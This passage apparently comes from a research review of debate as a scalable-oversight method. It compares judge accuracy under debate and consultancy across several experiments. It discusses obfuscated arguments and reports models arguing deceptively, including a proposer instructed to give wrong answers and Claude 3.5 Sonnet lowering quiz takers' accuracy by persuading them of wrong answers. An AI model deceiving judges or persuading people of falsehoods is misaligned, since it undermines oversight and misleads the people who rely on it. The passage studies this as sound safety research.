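The newer experiments mostly suggest that debate holds up better than a lone advisor as the speakers become more skilled. In the 2024 training experiment, accuracy rose four points with debate but showed no upward trend with consultancy. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge's verdicts worsened faster without a critic. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human experts deceived far better than GPT-4 did, and debate had an advantage only with the humans. The judge's growing errors in Wells and colleagues' experiment show that debate can also become much less accurate, though the proposers still learned more than a lone proposer did.

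The pattern can't continue indefinitely. If deception became so good that judges could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones, accuracy would be about 50% in both debate and consultancy. Compared with Rahman and colleagues' figures, accuracy would fall by 20 percentage points in debate and 10 in consultancy, eliminating debate's advantage. Obfuscated arguments could have this effect because they leave the honest debater nothing specific to point out.

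### Whether models argue poorly for falsehoods

There is some evidence that current models are bad at defending answers they think are wrong, so these concerns may be premature. Carro and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for positions that matched their own beliefs. When Kenton and colleagues instructed a proposer to give wrong answers, it at first reasoned carelessly and sometimes revealed that it was trying to mislead. During training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because it could win more easily with correct answers. The team calls this a mild test, since the model was following an instruction and had not learned to deceive for reasons of its own.

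But the 2025 study used subjective questions, which have no correct answers. It shows that a model has an advantage when it argues for what it believes, and that advantage would help a wrong answer if the model were confidently mistaken. Even on factual questions, models can already argue well for the wrong side. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for wrong answers, it lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15 percentage points, about twice as much as paid human persuaders did.

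Even if the reply were correct, it would be a weak argument for debate, because a model that defends falsehoods badly is also easier to catch in consultancy. If this raised b by ten points, consultancy would become five points more accurate, and debate's advantage would grow only if its own accuracy rose by more than five points.
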